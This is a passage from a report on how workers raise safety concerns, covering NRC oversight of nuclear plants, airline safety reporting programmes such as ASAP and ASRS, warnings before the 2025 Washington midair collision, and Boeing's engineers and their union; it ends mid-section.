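The median operating site had three allegations in 2024. Vogtle's numbers were high while a large workforce was building two new reactors, and they fell as construction finished. Millstone now has far fewer allegations than the 42 a year it had in the 1990s. The drop is consistent with its reforms having lasted, but Millstone also has one fewer working reactor.

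The NRC reached opposite conclusions about the increases at Saint Lucie and Quad Cities, although they look similar. At Quad Cities, its inspectors spoke to 179 people and judged that workers were comfortable raising concerns. At Saint Lucie, an assessor's team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors. The team found that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their chain of command.

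Inspectors had also interviewed 12 people from other departments at Saint Lucie. They felt free to raise concerns, but most were hesitant to use the employee concerns programme. The NRC had received six retaliation complaints and the company none, so workers were evidently more willing to go to the regulator than to their employer's programme.

The NRC closed all six retaliation complaints as unsubstantiated, and two of the workers had chosen not to pursue theirs. Yet it did substantiate the general fear in the operations department. Both findings can be true, because managers can frighten workers without doing anything to any one of them that meets the legal test for retaliation. The findings also show a weakness in handling complaints one at a time, since the 75 interviews revealed a pattern that the six cases had not.

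The NRC found no new problems when it returned to Saint Lucie in March 2025. Allegations about the plant fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which counts allegations from all sources outside the agency. The drop probably reflects a real improvement, but allegations would also fall if workers had given up on reporting to the NRC.

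### Fewer inspections from 2026

The NRC now looks less often for the kind of fear it found at Saint Lucie. A 2024 law and a 2025 executive order required it to make its oversight more efficient. In February 2026 its staff proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical reactor by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The plan would have ended the regular team inspections of how plants find and fix problems.

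Commissioner Marzano objected that the NRC might miss early signs of a declining safety culture and turn "a proactive process into a reactive one" (Marzano, 2026, *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*). Marzano proposed keeping the team inspections in a smaller form, and the Commission agreed in March (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The teams now visit every three years instead of every two, have two members instead of four, and examine only the corrective action programme instead of four areas.

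Inspectors are no longer required to check whether workers feel free to raise concerns. Under the procedure in force since 1 September 2026, they "may" choose this as one of the issues they examine each year. The procedure still includes questions for them to ask, such as how managers react when a safety concern delays the schedule, and lists warning signs, such as allegations rising to twice the industry average.

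Weaver argued in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the changes would make the NRC more efficient while keeping oversight effective. NRC inspectors still work at every plant, and an increase in allegations can still prompt a closer look. But the NRC will rely more on workers to complain before it asks whether they are afraid to do so. Workers at Saint Lucie did complain, but allegations might not increase at a plant where workers feared the NRC would expose them or thought it would do nothing.

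### Unions at nuclear sites

A union could ask its members the same questions every month without needing the NRC's permission or budget. There is little evidence on how often unions at nuclear sites do this. Kerr-McGee is a single case, and it involved a union fighting for survival. The nuclear evidence here includes no study like Morantz's comparison of coal mines. Such a study would be hard to carry out because the United States has fewer than 60 operating nuclear sites and serious accidents are very rare.

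Hanford, a former weapons site in Washington state, shows what a stronger union can do. Contractors there manage underground tanks of radioactive and chemical waste, and workers had complained for years that vapours from the tanks made them ill. In July 2016 the Hanford Atomic Metal Trades Council, which represents several unions at the site, called a halt to work at some of the tanks. Within weeks the contractor agreed to wider use of supplied air, so that workers would not have to breathe the air around the tanks. The vapours threatened the union's own members, though, so the case is weak evidence of whether it would stop work over a danger to the public.

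France gives elected staff representatives a formal role in nuclear safety, and unions can nominate candidates first. Every workplace with a major nuclear installation must have a health and safety commission, whatever its size. A representative who sees a serious and imminent danger can issue a formal alert, and the employer must then investigate with the representative at once. If they disagree about the danger, the matter goes to a staff committee within 24 hours and the labour inspectorate is informed. An American concerns programme can also investigate, but the worker who reported the danger has no comparable right to take part.

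French unions also illustrate the worry that a union will put jobs before safety. They fought the closure of Fessenheim, the country's oldest nuclear plant, which shut in 2020. A union publicly defending a plant has a reason to keep quiet about expensive faults that might strengthen the case for closing it. A nuclear plant is often the largest employer in a remote area, so members may have no similar job to go to if it closes.

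The company has an even larger stake than the union in keeping the plant open, and it runs the concerns programme, so a worker who distrusts the union on this subject has little reason to trust the programme more. A union that opposes closure can still want repairs, since a plant that has a serious accident will probably never reopen. The union's silence would do the most harm if the union were the only way to raise a concern, but American workers can also go to the NRC without asking their union or employer.

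## Airline safety reports reviewed jointly by union, company and regulator

Unions have a formal role in safety reporting at American airlines, which they lack in the nuclear industry. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots can report their own mistakes to a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the pilot. Mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers (who plan and follow flights from the ground) can have programmes too.

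A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has broken a federal rule, so reporting the error means admitting a violation. If nobody else noticed, staying silent lowers the pilot's risk of punishment, but if a confusing instruction caused the error, it may also mislead the next crew.

### How a report moves through the programme

An airline starts a programme by signing a memorandum of understanding with the FAA and, usually, the union. The FAA circular governing these agreements, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), includes a template, and the FAA rejects memoranda that depart from the circular. Any signatory can withdraw at any time and for any reason, though reports already in progress keep their protection.

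Suppose a captain enters the wrong altitude in the autopilot, and the aircraft climbs 400 feet too high before the first officer notices. The captain sends a report to the airline's ASAP manager, who passes it to the event review committee. The manager may remove the captain's name at first so that members who know the captain aren't biased. But the committee can interview the captain, so anonymity within the committee isn't guaranteed. FAA's *Lessons Learned and Best Practices for ERC Members* (2025) promises confidentiality only outside the committee.

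If a captain reports an event and the first officer doesn't, the joint review committee can offer the first officer a chance to report it too. A first officer who declines may face an ordinary FAA investigation, so each pilot has a reason to report whenever the other might.

The committee then decides whether the report qualifies. Since 2018 the law has required it to presume that a report qualifies unless it finds a ground for exclusion. Reckless conduct and deliberate rule-breaking are grounds, except where a captain broke a rule to deal with an emergency. The FAA's "Big Five" are also grounds: criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. The committee must also exclude events outside the employee's job, and it may exclude a repeat of a mistake it has already tried to correct.

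The members must reach a consensus on whether to accept the report and what to do about it, which means each must find the decision acceptable, even if they don't think it is the best one. Their bosses are not supposed to overrule them, and according to the circular, a programme will eventually fail if they do. If the members can't agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it, so the union can influence that decision but can't veto it.

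For the captain in the example, the committee might recommend counselling or a simulator session. The airline should keep this out of the captain's training record and personnel file. If the captain completes it to the committee's satisfaction, the case closes. If not, the committee excludes the report and the FAA can investigate.

The airline can't use the contents of a report to discipline its author, unless the committee has excluded the report under the Big Five. It can still punish the author using information it obtained independently, such as a complaint from air traffic control. Pilots and airlines have fought hard over this use of independent information.

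The committee can also recommend that the airline change a procedure or a checklist. The airline may adopt, modify or reject the recommendation, and if it rejects it, the ASAP manager records the reason. The committee therefore has more power over pilots than over the company, since a pilot who refuses retraining loses the programme's protection.

### What the regulator would not otherwise hear

The FAA calls a report "sole-source" when all the available evidence of an event comes from the programme. These reports are the best measure of what the programme adds, because the regulator would probably never have learned of the events otherwise.

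When the FAA asked airlines about the benefits of the programme, the most common answer was that it gave them safety data they could not otherwise obtain. This accounted for 16 of the 117 answers, according to the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011). *Best Practices for Airline Safety Event Review Committees*, a separate study of high-performing committees by the American Institutes for Research, also concluded that much of the reported information would otherwise be unknown. Both findings are informed judgements, not counts of reports that were the only source of their information. Airlines keep the records, and even federal auditors have been unable to see them.

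The airlines' most common difficulty was persuading employees that reporting was better than staying silent, because employees feared reprisals or didn't trust the programme. A union representative on the committee should help, because someone the pilots chose can see how the airline and the FAA treat each report. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a large pilots' union, trains its members for this role. ALPA's *Last Training Prepares Pilots to Lead Safety Committees and Support Safety Programs* (2026) describes a course where pilots heard from the FAA's ASAP office and then practised in mock committee sessions.

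The programme does not require a union to take part. FAA's *About ASAP* lists the regulator and the company as required partners and labour associations as optional. Since January 2026, a corporation has been able to cover all its employees with a single memorandum, under FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* (2026). The committee then includes a representative of the employees or, where there is one, their union. Comparing reporting with and without a union would show how much the union contributes, but it would require the airlines' confidential records.

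Participation is wide among larger airlines. In January 2011, 62 of the 94 carriers that operated under the FAA's main airline rules had a programme. FedEx, with 376 aircraft, was the largest without one. Most of the other non-participants were small, and the most common reason airlines gave for staying out was lack of size or resources. Airlines gave disagreements between union and company as a reason in four of 44 answers. The programme has since spread beyond airlines, and FAA's *Active ASAP Participants* (2023) includes the Mayo Clinic and Madison Square Garden. Boeing and its unions have also tried to extend the model to manufacturing.

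A single airline's committee sees only that airline's reports. To find wider patterns, the FAA and the industry built the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system, which combines reports and flight data from many carriers. In one early study, its analysts looked into a rise in cockpit warnings that aircraft were too close to the ground. They traced it to differences in equipment, local air traffic procedures and how controllers' minimum altitudes had been calculated. A joint industry and government team then adopted several remedies, including better navigation procedures and a review of the minimum altitudes.

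### The 2009 audit

The most detailed criticism of the programme is the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009). At the time, 73 carriers took part under 172 memoranda. Of these, 66 covered pilots, 44 dispatchers, 43 mechanics and only 14 flight attendants. The auditors began work because an FAA inspector complained about a death.

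On 16 January 2006, an airliner's engine killed a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, who was looking for an oil leak while two pilots ran the engine at high power. Within 24 hours the pilots filed a report asking for protection under ASAP, and their airline's committee later accepted it. The committee's company and union members received the report straight away, but its FAA member saw it only when the committee met, a week after the accident.

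The FAA's member of the committee had once been a pilot for the same airline. When another inspector complained confidentially about the committee's decision, he passed that inspector's statement to the airline and union members, saying they were entitled to it. The auditors called this a conflict of interest and noted that such complaints were supposed to be protected by confidentiality. The regulator is on the committee to stop the company and union from looking after their own people, which an inspector with loyalties of his own may fail to do.

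Some scrutiny continued after the decision. The FAA's own investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline, and the pilots received letters warning that their "careless operation" might have endangered passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, listed poor training of contract mechanics as a contributing factor. It also blamed the airport for not telling people about its ban on running engines above idle near the terminal.

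The auditors argued that accidents don't belong in ASAP because investigators will look into them anyway. The FAA replied that pilots trust the programme, so they may be more candid in a report filed within a day of an accident than in a later interview with an investigator. The auditors rejected this, saying that professionals should understand their duty to be candid with federal investigators. But ASAP assumes that people won't be candid under threat of punishment, so the FAA had the stronger argument on that point. The auditors were right, though, that an accident report gives the regulator much less new information than a report of something nobody else saw. The current circular still doesn't list accidents among its exclusions.

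The audit's other main criticism was that reporting a problem often seemed to change little. One carrier received 310 reports in a quarter, but the FAA's summary listed only three safety improvements and gave no details of the other reports. Altitude errors and missed checklist items came up quarter after quarter. Missed checklist items were one airline's most serious problem in early 2006. The airline planned to stress them in retraining, but they still appeared in the next two quarterly reports.

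Repeated reports don't prove that the retraining failed, because an airline flying thousands of trips will always have some altitude errors, and reporting bias makes any change in their number hard to interpret. The inspectors' response is better evidence. They only listed the problems and sent the report to headquarters, without flagging the repeats or examining the airline's remedies.

The FAA itself surveyed some of the pilots' committees. Of the ten that replied in 2005, four had made recommendations that their company had not carried out. The same was true of four of the twelve that replied in 2006 and none of the four that replied in 2007. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that union and regulator together could not always get an airline to act.

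In the same surveys, five of ten members in 2005 and two of twelve in 2006 said that outsiders regarded the committee as a way to "get out of jail free". The auditors found people in the FAA, airlines and unions who thought any corrective action was inappropriate once a pilot had filed a report. Pilots at one carrier objected even when committee members only asked for more information. A common worry about unions is that they defend members who have made mistakes, but here some managers and regulators shared the pilots' view.

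ALPA told the auditors that many pilots regarded extra simulator training or a check ride (a test of their flying) as punishment. A committee may intend a check ride as help, but a pilot can fail it. The FAA accepted seven of the audit's eight recommendations in full and agreed to make clear that people who filed reports could still face administrative action, such as a warning letter. But since October 2015 it has not issued such letters for accepted reports, so pilots in the El Paso crew's position would no longer receive them.

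### When pilots and airlines fell out

By the time the auditors published their report, pilots' safety reporting programmes had lapsed at four airlines. Delta's pilots left theirs in December 2006, American's programme ended in October 2008, and pilots at Comair and US Airways also withdrew. The disputes at all four airlines involved what an airline could do to a pilot who had reported a mistake.

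At Delta, the pilots' representatives objected to the airline's policy of ordering check rides and other corrective action for pilots who had filed reports. Delta's managers said the union wanted the company to leave these pilots alone and thought it wrong even to interview them. At American, the union and the airline could not agree on how far to limit discipline when the airline had learned of an event independently of a pilot's report. This mattered to pilots because radar and flight recorders reveal many errors even if no one reports them. It also mattered to the airline, because if discipline were limited in these cases, a pilot who knew that others had seen a mistake could file a report mainly to escape punishment.

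According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008), the dispute over the programme took place during contract negotiations. American had been a pioneer of such programmes, and airlines around the world had copied its version. The foundation's president, William Voss, said nobody should let safety "become a bargaining chip" and blamed distrust between labour and management.

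The auditors' explanation and Voss's lead to different conclusions about the union. If the dispute was about discipline, American's pilots were defending the protection that makes people willing to report. If either side was using the programme as leverage in pay negotiations, it was putting passengers at risk. The two motives are hard to separate during contract talks, and both may have been present.

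The FAA urged Delta's pilots to return to the programme, and they did in January 2009, after 25 months away. According to Defense Daily, the new agreement copied one already used by pilots at Northwest, which had merged with Delta. US Airways and its pilots agreed to restart their programme a few months later. American's pilots followed about a week after that, FlightGlobal reported, and their union said the new terms gave pilots the protections they needed and the airline the basics it required. The FAA's 2011 figures list Comair as a participating airline but don't show which of its employees were covered.

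American's final agreement came within about a week of what the union called a concerted effort to revive the programme. This suggests that the remaining differences were fairly small and that the sides could have settled them sooner if they had been on better terms. The Delta agreement supports this reading, since a workable model already existed at another airline.

The lapses are the clearest evidence that a union-backed channel can fail when labour relations break down. ASAP does badly on Lord Denning's test of what an employer could withdraw in a quarrel, because either the employer or the union can still end the whole programme. Neither the auditors nor the foundation linked an accident to the lapses, and nobody can count the reports that pilots would have filed. But a programme meant to catch rare dangers needs to run continuously, and Delta's was closed to pilots for more than two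 years.

### NASA's system, which needs no union

Pilots at those airlines could still report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. The FAA and NASA set it up after TWA flight 514 crashed in 1974, and it opened in April 1976. The FAA funds it and offers incentives to report, while NASA acts as a neutral third party. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system was designed to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

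Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System without their employer or a union signing anything, so a dispute between an airline and its pilots can't shut it down. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert the authorities to hazards, and put reports in a database that anyone can search. The system doesn't accept reports of accidents, which NASA passes to the FAA and the NTSB.

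NASA's reporting channel is more independent and open than ASAP. But NASA can't retrain a crew or change an airline's checklist, and it has no committee where a union representative can press the airline for an answer. Many employees use both channels. In its reply to the audit, the FAA said that at least 60 per cent of the reports NASA received from airline employees were also ASAP reports.

### Controllers' reports before the Washington collision

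The FAA and the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, jointly run the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which is modelled on the pilots' programme. The FAA both regulates air traffic and employs most American controllers, so different parts of the same agency hold the employer's and regulator's seats. A separate arrangement lets airlines' committees see events from the controllers' side.

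On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying a published route down the Potomac River that passed close to the approach to runway 33. Its crew had twice told the controller that they had the airliner in sight and would keep clear of it.

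The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) shows that people had been reporting similar dangers for years. The table gives the number of reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The periods differ because the board used whatever data each organisation supplied.

| System | Who reports | Period | Close calls | Who could see the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
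| ASAP | Mainly pilots | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| ATSAP | Controllers | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA's air traffic arm, ASIAS |
| Mandatory reports | Controllers | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA's air traffic arm, ASIAS |
| FAA near-collision database | Pilots and controllers | Jan 1987 to Mar 2021 | 30 | FAA, and the public until 2021 |
| NASA's ASRS | Anyone in aviation | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Public |
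| Army near-miss reports | Army personnel | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |

Pilots used ASAP far more often than the others, filing about 18 of these reports a year. The protection it offers may be one reason, though airline pilots also face the danger on every approach.

Some of the public reports to NASA closely resembled the accident. One pilot landing on runway 33 described a helicopter whose crew confirmed they could see the aeroplane and then seemed to turn straight into its path. Controllers described how hard it was to handle aeroplanes and helicopters at the same time, as one controller was doing on the night of the collision. Combining the two jobs increased that controller's workload and made him less aware of the traffic, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony by the board's chair. Other reports described helicopters flying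 above their permitted height. In April 2024 an airline pilot who had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter suggested better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters along the river.

The reporting systems worked in the sense that people noticed the hazard and described it to organisations that could study it. The two systems in the table that a union helped build conveyed the concern at least as well as the others, but the helicopter route did not change.

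The warnings were easy to miss among other reports. The 85 from pilots were about one in 190 of the ASAP reports related to the airport. The 90 mandatory reports from controllers were about one in 1,900. One common measure also made the airport look unremarkable. Onboard collision-avoidance systems issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with a national average of 21.7.

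Radar data gave a stronger warning. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Many of the crews were probably keeping apart by sight, as the rules allowed. But the FAA did not routinely combine such data for analysis, so nobody regularly compared it with pilots' and controllers' reports.

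The Army's battalion in Washington held no hazard reports about the helicopter routes, and the brigade's pilots had not filed a hazard report of any kind in the year before the crash. American soldiers can't unionise, which might explain the lack of reports, but there are other possible explanations. A crew that never sees a passing airliner has nothing to report, and the Army had no programme for checking flight data afterwards. When analysts traced the aircraft behind some of the collision-avoidance alerts, nearly all the helicopters they could identify belonged to police or medical operators.

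A pilots' event review committee could advise crews to watch for helicopters or urge the airline to complain, but only the FAA could move the route. Controllers were closer to the part of the FAA that managed the airspace, and they had a working group on helicopters at the tower, but the route remained in use. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026) includes the working group in its account of air traffic control for the board.

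The board blamed the placement of the route and several organisations' failure to deal with known risks, according to AVweb's *NTSB DCA Midair Collision Was Preventable*. Its final report found that the FAA had failed to act on repeated warnings of a growing danger, according to the summary in AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The board also criticised the FAA's safety culture and made 33 recommendations to the agency. At a hearing in May 2026, senators pressed the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, on how quickly and fully the agency was carrying them out, according to the *Hearing Report* (2026) from AAAE, an association of airport managers.

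## Boeing's engineers and machinists

Boeing's engineers are a good test of whether a union helps workers raise safety concerns when the people at risk are strangers. Unlike pilots, who may die with their passengers if they overlook a danger, engineers are usually not on the plane when a flight-control system they misjudged fails. They are also well paid, and a union represents most of those in the Seattle area.

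### Two unions, and engineers who act for the FAA

The engineers' union is the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), which dates from 1946, according to SPEEA's *Latest News*. Ghosh's *Boeing averts strike as engineers ratify deal* reports that it bargains for about 13,000 engineers and scientists and more than 4,000 technicians and analysts. District 751 of the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM 751) represents more than 30,000 of Boeing's aircraft production workers. Both unions can shut down much of Boeing's work. SPEEA struck for 40 days in 2000 and the machinists for seven weeks in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Boeing engineers, technical workers reject contract offer*.

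More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and carry out inspections on behalf of the FAA, which doesn't have the staff to check every part of a new aircraft. While doing this work, they must act independently of Boeing and follow the FAA's rules, according to the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*. They can take a concern to either Boeing or the FAA, which in principle puts them in a better position than most workers.

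### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The union SPEEA had represented Boeing's engineers for decades by then, which suggests that having a union is not enough to stop a danger to the public.

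The House transportation committee's September 2020 report on the 737 MAX drew on internal documents and interviews to show that several people at Boeing had noticed parts of the problem. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Some of the FAA's delegates knew of the simulator result, but the agency did not.

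In December 2015 an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. The next year someone else asked what would happen if the readings were faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down, but it kept operating in both crashes.

The delegates didn't reliably watch for problems on the FAA's behalf either. In 2013 one agreed to a plan to avoid describing MCAS as a new function, because calling it new could have meant more certification work and pilot training. When Boeing surveyed its delegates in November 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

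One of the most forceful warnings came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle. In June 2018 he urged the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because tired staff and late parts were causing mistakes. Boeing kept it running. His warning was about manufacturing, not MCAS, and as a manager he was not in the unions' bargaining units.

In the committee's account, people raised their doubts with colleagues and managers and, after the second crash, through an internal ethics complaint. SPEEA plays no part in that account. The committee doesn't explain why, but three reasons seem likely. An engineer whose question gets a reassuring answer has no complaint to bring to a union. Delegates already had a route to the FAA. And SPEEA's procedures suited employment disputes much better than doubts about a design.

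A draft of the union's contract from the August 2026 negotiations (SPEEA, 2026) allows roughly one workplace representative for every 200 employees, or about 85 for the whole workforce. While in office, representatives have the highest rating for keeping their jobs in a layoff, and they can investigate employees' complaints during working hours. But before speaking to an employee, a representative must get permission from that employee's supervisor and tell the supervisor what the complaint is about. That may be acceptable in a dispute about overtime, but it would expose an engineer who wanted to confidentially raise a doubt about a sensor.

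The 737 MAX shows that union membership alone does not ensure that engineers will stop a dangerous design. It is weaker evidence about how well a union would do with a confidential channel for design concerns, because nobody at Boeing had one. Even such a channel might not have worked, because the simulator result and the question about the sensor came three years apart. A union representative would have needed to know about both, and enough about flight controls to see the connection.

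### The expert panel of 2024

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. A 24-member panel carried out the review from March 2023 to February 2024. Six members represented unions, including Rich Plunkett of SPEEA and Jon Holden, the president of IAM 751. The others came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, other manufacturers, universities and a law firm.

The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and the two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with people at Boeing and the FAA, from line workers to a member of Boeing's board. Its methods were mainly qualitative, so the report seldom shows how many people held a view. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

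The panel found that managers who decided employees' pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain, which made some employees hesitate to report. Boeing had moved the FAA's delegates under separate management to protect them. The panel thought this had helped, but delegates could still be punished through their salary or the ranking that decides who is furloughed. Some delegates said that after they raised concerns, their bosses treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for.

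Boeing had several reporting systems, and employees didn't understand which to use or when. They doubted that Speak Up, the company's confidential online system, would keep them anonymous, and most preferred to tell their manager. The panel couldn't verify that anyone tracked concerns raised with managers through to resolution. Employees who filed reports often never learned the outcome. The panel observed that Boeing's slogan for the habits it wanted was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but that "speak" got plenty of attention and the other two got little or none.

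One of the panel's 53 recommendations was to set up an ASAP, like those at airlines, at every Boeing site. SPEEA had proposed an ASAP to Boeing on 31 January 2024, less than four weeks before the report came out and while Plunkett was still on the panel, so he had an obvious interest in that recommendation. But 18 of the 24 members didn't represent a union, and the FAA later agreed with all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

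Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak but that "there is more work to do", according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*.

### Two engineers and their performance reviews

Two months after the panel reported, SPEEA publicised a case that closely matched the panel's findings. According to SPEEA (2024), two engineers acting for the FAA in 2022 insisted that Boeing redo an analysis of the onboard computer networks on the 777 and 787 to follow new FAA guidance. Managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. The engineers won after nearly six months, with the FAA's support, and Boeing redid the analysis.

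Both engineers received identical negative evaluations at their next performance reviews, which affect raises, promotions and the risk of being laid off. SPEEA says their manager admitted marking them down because managers on the two aircraft programmes, who had lost the argument, asked him to. The union met Boeing's labour relations staff several times, but the company refused to change the evaluations. One engineer left. The other filed a Speak Up complaint, which Boeing had to report to the FAA because it involved a delegate.

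Boeing told the remaining engineer that the complaint met neither the legal threshold for interference nor the definition of retaliation, and closed the case. It told reporters in April 2024 that its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of either. SPEEA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board on 18 April 2024 after Boeing refused to show it the report the company had sent to the FAA. The charge was about access to that report, so a ruling for the union would not have settled whether Boeing had retaliated. No official finding on that question is known.

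If SPEEA's account is right, Boeing responded to the safety concern by redoing the analysis. The two engineers had raised it with the FAA's authority behind them. The union became involved afterwards, to deal with the consequences for the two men, and had not got either evaluation changed by the time of its statement.

In another case, an administrative law judge found on 22 March 2024 that Boeing had punished some of its training pilots in April 2020 for their union activity. The case was not about safety reports, but workers who believe their employer is hostile to their union may think it riskier to raise safety concerns through the union.

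### The growth of Speak Up

Boeing launched its Speak Up reporting system in 2019. Reports rose sharply after 5 January 2024, when a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Bloomberg's *Boeing Working With Union, FAA to Review Employee Safety Reports* (2024) reported that submissions in the first two months of 2024 were more than 500 per cent higher than a year earlier. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives an increase of 220 per cent for the whole of 2024. By 2025 the annual number was nearly four times that of 2023.

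These figures suggest that reports surged after the accident, then fell to a level that was still high. An increase of more than 500 per cent means over six times as many reports. If the 2023 reports were spread evenly over the year, the rate in the last ten months of 2024 would have been about 2.6 times the 2023 rate. Reports then grew by less than 25 per cent in 2025.

Boeing attributes the growth to increasing trust in the process. That may be partly right, but a frightening accident and mandatory training for nearly 160,000 employees would also have produced more reports, as would a rise in defects. The totals don't show how many reports were correct or how many led to a repair.

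Boeing also changed how Speak Up works. A report no longer goes to the direct manager of the person who filed it, and employees can follow its progress on a private dashboard. These changes address two of the panel's criticisms. Boeing still runs the investigation, though, and an employee who thinks its answer is wrong has no independent person inside the process to argue their case.

The best evidence of improvement comes from surveys of the FAA's delegates, which an outside company ran for Boeing with FAA oversight. The share who perceived interference during the previous year fell from 13.9 per cent in 2022 to 12.1 per cent in 2023 and 8.9 per cent in 2024. Boeing says the improvement from 2022 to 2025 was statistically significant. About two-thirds of the more than 900 delegates replied in 2024, so 8.9 per cent is still more than 50 people. Those most afraid of Boeing may not have replied.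 The 2016 figure of 39 per cent isn't comparable, because that survey asked about potential undue pressure.

### The joint review that SPEEA proposed

SPEEA's January 2024 proposal would have had the union and the FAA handle reports with Boeing, and would have protected the engineers, technical staff and pilots who made them. SPEEA said members could then come forward whenever they spot a design or production error "or make one themselves", according to *SPEEA Welcomes FAA Report on Boeing Safety Culture; Calls for Change* (2024), published by its parent union, IFPTE. The proposed arrangement resembles airlines' event review committees.

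Plunkett and Anderson (2024), in *Status report*, a SPEEA memo, objected that Boeing's counterproposal would severely restrict the programme and limit union and regulator oversight of Speak Up. They also wrote that Boeing had declined to sign a letter protecting employees who speak out, and that its leaders thought the FAA did not require union involvement and that it was not necessary at the time. This is the union's version of Boeing's position. Boeing has publicly said that it strictly prohibits retaliation and that its employees "are not retaliated against for speaking up".

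SPEEA also had its own interests to protect. In the same memo, the union lists decisions that it says harmed safety, and many of them also moved its members' work elsewhere. For example, Boeing had relocated or eliminated more than 60 per cent of one group of SPEEA-represented planning jobs in ten years. Three days after the expert panel reported, SPEEA cited it in contract talks for about two dozen technical and safety pilots, although pay was the most contentious issue, according to IFPTE's *Pilot Contract Talks Illustrate Boeing Safety Culture Problems* (2024). The safety argument may still be right, since losing experienced planners could well harm both the union and the aircraft, but the union's interests give managers a reason to suspect that a safety committee would become another place to bargain.

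Boeing did accept joint review with the machinists. The expert panel learned that Boeing, IAM 751 and the FAA had an ASAP agreement in Washington state. In May 2024, Boeing announced that a committee of the three would review concerns that employees raised through Speak Up. A company spokesman said the collaboration had begun in 2023, before the door plug accident. So Boeing had no objection in principle to sharing reports with a union and the regulator.

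Boeing hasn't explained why it treated the two unions differently. One possible reason is that production-line mistakes are more like pilots' mistakes, since a mechanic who drills a hole in the wrong place can report a single event with a clear remedy. An engineer may instead be disputing assumptions, which could delay a whole programme, and a company might be much less willing to involve outsiders in that dispute.

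The machinists' strike that autumn slowed Boeing's work on its safety culture, according to *Strike slows Boeing’s march toward improving safety culture* (Hamilton, 2024). It is unclear how much the joint committee has achieved since. Boeing's 2026 summary of its safety work describes the growth of Speak Up but doesn't mention the committee.

### The 2026 contract

SPEEA and Boeing negotiated a full contract in 2026 for the first time since 2012. The offer that reached members in August included a "Bi-Party agreement", which SPEEA's *2026 Prof and Tech Contract Summary* (2026) describes as similar to an ASAP. Members could raise safety issues without fear of reprisal, and a committee of Boeing and SPEEA would work through them. The summary mentions no role for the FAA.

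In an airline's programme, the FAA's member decides whether to accept a report when the others can't agree. If the committee had only Boeing and SPEEA on it, a disagreement would presumably leave the decision with Boeing, unless the union took the matter elsewhere. SPEEA would still learn of concerns it might otherwise never hear about, and could notice when several engineers in different groups were worried about the same system.

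On 21 August members rejected the offer, by 64 per cent among the engineers and about 72 per cent among the technicians. Several told Reuters that the pay rises were too small. The union also cited its members' "deep mistrust of Boeing leaders", according to American Machinist's *Boeing Averts a Strike by Engineers, Techs*. Boeing improved its terms in September, and on 1 October SPEEA announced that both groups had ratified the contract, which runs until October 2030. Only 53.5 per cent of the technicians' votes were in favour.

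American Machinist's account of the final deal covers pay, home working and overtime, but not whether the safety committee survived. The table shows the status of the four arrangements in late 2026.

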